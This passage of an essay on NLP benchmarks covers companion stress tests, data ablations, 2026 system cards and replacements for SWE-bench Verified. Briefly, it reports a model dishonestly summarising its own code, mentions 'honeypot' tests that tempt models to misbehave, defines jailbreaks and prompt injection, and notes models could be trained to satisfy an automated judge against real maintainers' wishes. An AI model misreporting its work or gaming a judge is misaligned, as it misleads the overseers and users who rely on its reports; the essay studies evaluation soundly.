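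Linzen wanted reviewers to insist on a complete breakdown by linguistic phenomenon, at least in an appendix, with a discussion of any notable patterns. The leaderboard could also put authors' desire for records to better use by adding headline measures that reward a large gain in one category even if the model does slightly worse in others. But some of these records would be due to luck, because a benchmark with many small categories gives every model many chances to do unusually well in one.

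Heinzerling's 2019 article in The Gradient put more of the burden on datasets. Engineers often remove part of a model to see whether the part matters, a procedure called ablation. Heinzerling proposed four ablations for data:

- **Hide part of the input.** If a model still does well, it didn't need the missing part.
- **Shuffle the words or sentences.** If the score holds, the model isn't using their order.
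- **Assign random labels to some or all examples.** If the score barely changes, the model probably learned little about the task.
- **Replace nouns or verbs at random.** If the score holds, the model may be relying on sentence length or on small words such as "not."

The third is the least convincing when only a tenth of the labels change, because a model can learn a task properly from data with some wrong labels. The other three test directly for shortcuts.

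A new dataset would start in a "public beta," during which authors could claim only that a model did well on the dataset, not that it could do the task. Anyone who used the dataset would also have to run the ablations until researchers were reasonably sure it contained no simple shortcuts.

Heinzerling also wanted model builders to report a consistency score for every model, much as dataset builders already report how often their annotators agree. The score would measure how often a model's prediction stays the same when an edit changes the wording but not the meaning. Like gender parity, it makes sense only alongside accuracy, and it depends on the edits preserving the meaning.

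These proposals have not become standard practice. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, compared 13 proposed remedies with eight common problems and found that none solved all eight. Adding edited test items, for example, makes a benchmark harder to game but doesn't fix wrong labels or reduce the dominance of English. They also cite a 2024 survey by Laskar and colleagues, which found that only 20.7% of 212 papers controlled for differences in prompts and settings well enough to compare models fairly.

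Gevers and colleagues offer two checklists, one for building benchmarks and one for using them. Writing seven years after GLUE, they also recommend supplementing standard benchmarks with small test suites as a direction for future research. These suites would represent real uses, such as analysing vaccine scepticism in Dutch, and would be small enough for people to study the answers closely. They expect such suites to address all the problems they list, but they have not tested one.

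Developers could find legislation harder to ignore than a checklist. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be important for showing that high-risk systems meet the European Union AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also warn that many are not yet trustworthy enough for this kind of use.

### Why scores on companion tests rose

Later models did much better on several companion tests, including Breaking NLI and the SQuAD passages with distracting sentences. The tests would deserve much of the credit if developers had achieved this by working on the weaknesses the tests exposed.

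Pretraining explains at least part of the improvement. In the original GLUE experiments, Wang and colleagues added the pretrained network ELMo to a simple model. When they trained the model separately on each task, ELMo raised its score on double negation from 0.04 to 0.42, while its score on the whole diagnostic set hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.20. When they trained the model on all the tasks together, ELMo raised the double-negation score only from −0.08 to 0.02. Pretraining can therefore reduce a specific weakness that nobody designed it to address, but not reliably.

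Scale also accounts for much of the progress on the main benchmarks, such as T5's lead over BERT on SuperGLUE, and probably on many companion tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A better safety score may then mean only that the model is more capable, and a company could present ordinary progress as work on safety.

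A higher score on a stress test doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between that test and the main benchmark. RoBERTa beat a simple network from 2018 on the negation stress test, but its lead on MultiNLI was larger. It therefore scored 31 points lower on the stress test than on MultiNLI, compared with 19 points lower for the older network.

Researchers developed methods to fix the problems that companion tests had revealed. Linzen cites work by Min and colleagues (2020), who added training examples in which word order matters and made BERT's inferences more consistent with human judgment. Sagawa and colleagues' training method raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group of MultiNLI examples by 12 points. Both methods improved an existing model, so scale can't explain the gains. But evidence is lacking that the companies building the largest models adopted such methods because of the tests, and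 Linzen complained in 2020 that they had not.

The influence on people who build datasets is easier to see. Wang and colleagues checked GLUE's diagnostic set for artefacts with a method that Gururangan and colleagues had published the same year. Bowman and Dahl describe a later collection of inference examples, OCNLI, whose builders offered writers a bonus for avoiding overused words and constructions. If these patterns never enter the training data, no one has to persuade developers to remove them.

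### What AI companies reported in 2026

When AI companies release a model, they now publish a long report, often called a system card, that includes many targeted tests, particularly of safety. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 rarely gave harmful answers to harmful requests and also rarely refused harmless ones. Both results matter because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on the first measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals.

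Fairness tests are also still in use, at least at Anthropic, whose September report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes BBQ and a test for political bias.

"Robustness" has come to mean resistance to attack. The chapter with that title in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Neither part measures whether an ordinary user would get a different answer by rewording a question, which Heinzerling's consistency score was meant to measure. The negation figures for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 come from research by Yoon and colleagues rather than from a test that every developer has to report.

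Companies also choose which results to publish, so readers can't tell whether the unpublished ones were worse. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives results for "some of the internal safety evaluations" and refers readers to the previous model's card for the evaluation approach. Internal tests also make companies hard to compare, because outsiders can't run them on another developer's model. SuperGLUE's Winogender rule was weak, but it gave every model the same test.

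Longer reports don't ensure people read past the headline scores. Digital Applied (2026) wrote that most coverage of Anthropic's 319-page report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped at the main benchmark table. Later sections showed, for example, that the model gave a dishonest summary of its own code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Similarly, the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and 100% on a cybersecurity test.

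Like Jia and Liang with their distracting sentences, companies that use targeted safety tests face the question of whether training taught the model the ability or only how to pass the test. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model and to explain how training related to its "honeypot" test, in which a model gets a tempting opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

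### Replacing the main test

Developers can also respond to a flawed benchmark by abandoning it. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a leading test of AI programming. It gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs automatic tests on the code the model writes. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

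A companion test could have helped with only one of these faults. Fresh or reworded problems might show that a model had memorised the originals. But if the main test marks correct code as wrong, someone has to repair or replace it, because adding another column to the leaderboard doesn't correct the ranking.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades a model's code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This is a more demanding standard than passing automatic tests, because a maintainer may reject working code that is hard to read, causes problems elsewhere or changes more than it should. A companion suite might have reported these qualities separately. In *FrontierCode 2.0* they help determine whether the model gets credit at all, so a developer can't ignore them and keep the same rank.

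The effect on a ranking could be large. In this invented example, maintainers merge only changes that pass the automatic tests:

| Model | Changes that pass the tests | Passing changes that a maintainer would merge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 50% | 42.5% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 48.8% |
| C | 50% | 97.5% | 48.8% |

Model A would lead a benchmark that used only automatic tests, but it comes last when a maintainer must also find the code acceptable. Supporters of companion tests wanted this change in incentives, and they could get it without asking authors to publish an extra number.

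However, the new score gives less information. Models B and C tie, although B's developer should work on code quality and C's on solving more problems. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison. Readers cannot tell from that number alone whether the other changes failed to work or worked but were badly written.

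If a program or another model judges whether a maintainer would accept a change, developers can also train their models to satisfy that judge, including in ways a real maintainer would reject. Having maintainers review a sample of the accepted changes would reveal this, and that review would itself be a companion test.

New main tests also become too easy. SuperGLUE's builders chose tasks on which BERT still did badly, but the benchmark did not stay hard for long. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% to 100% on those three benchmarks, so they can barely distinguish it from a better model. A companion test can also become too easy, but its maintainers can replace it without interrupting the main benchmark's record of past scores.
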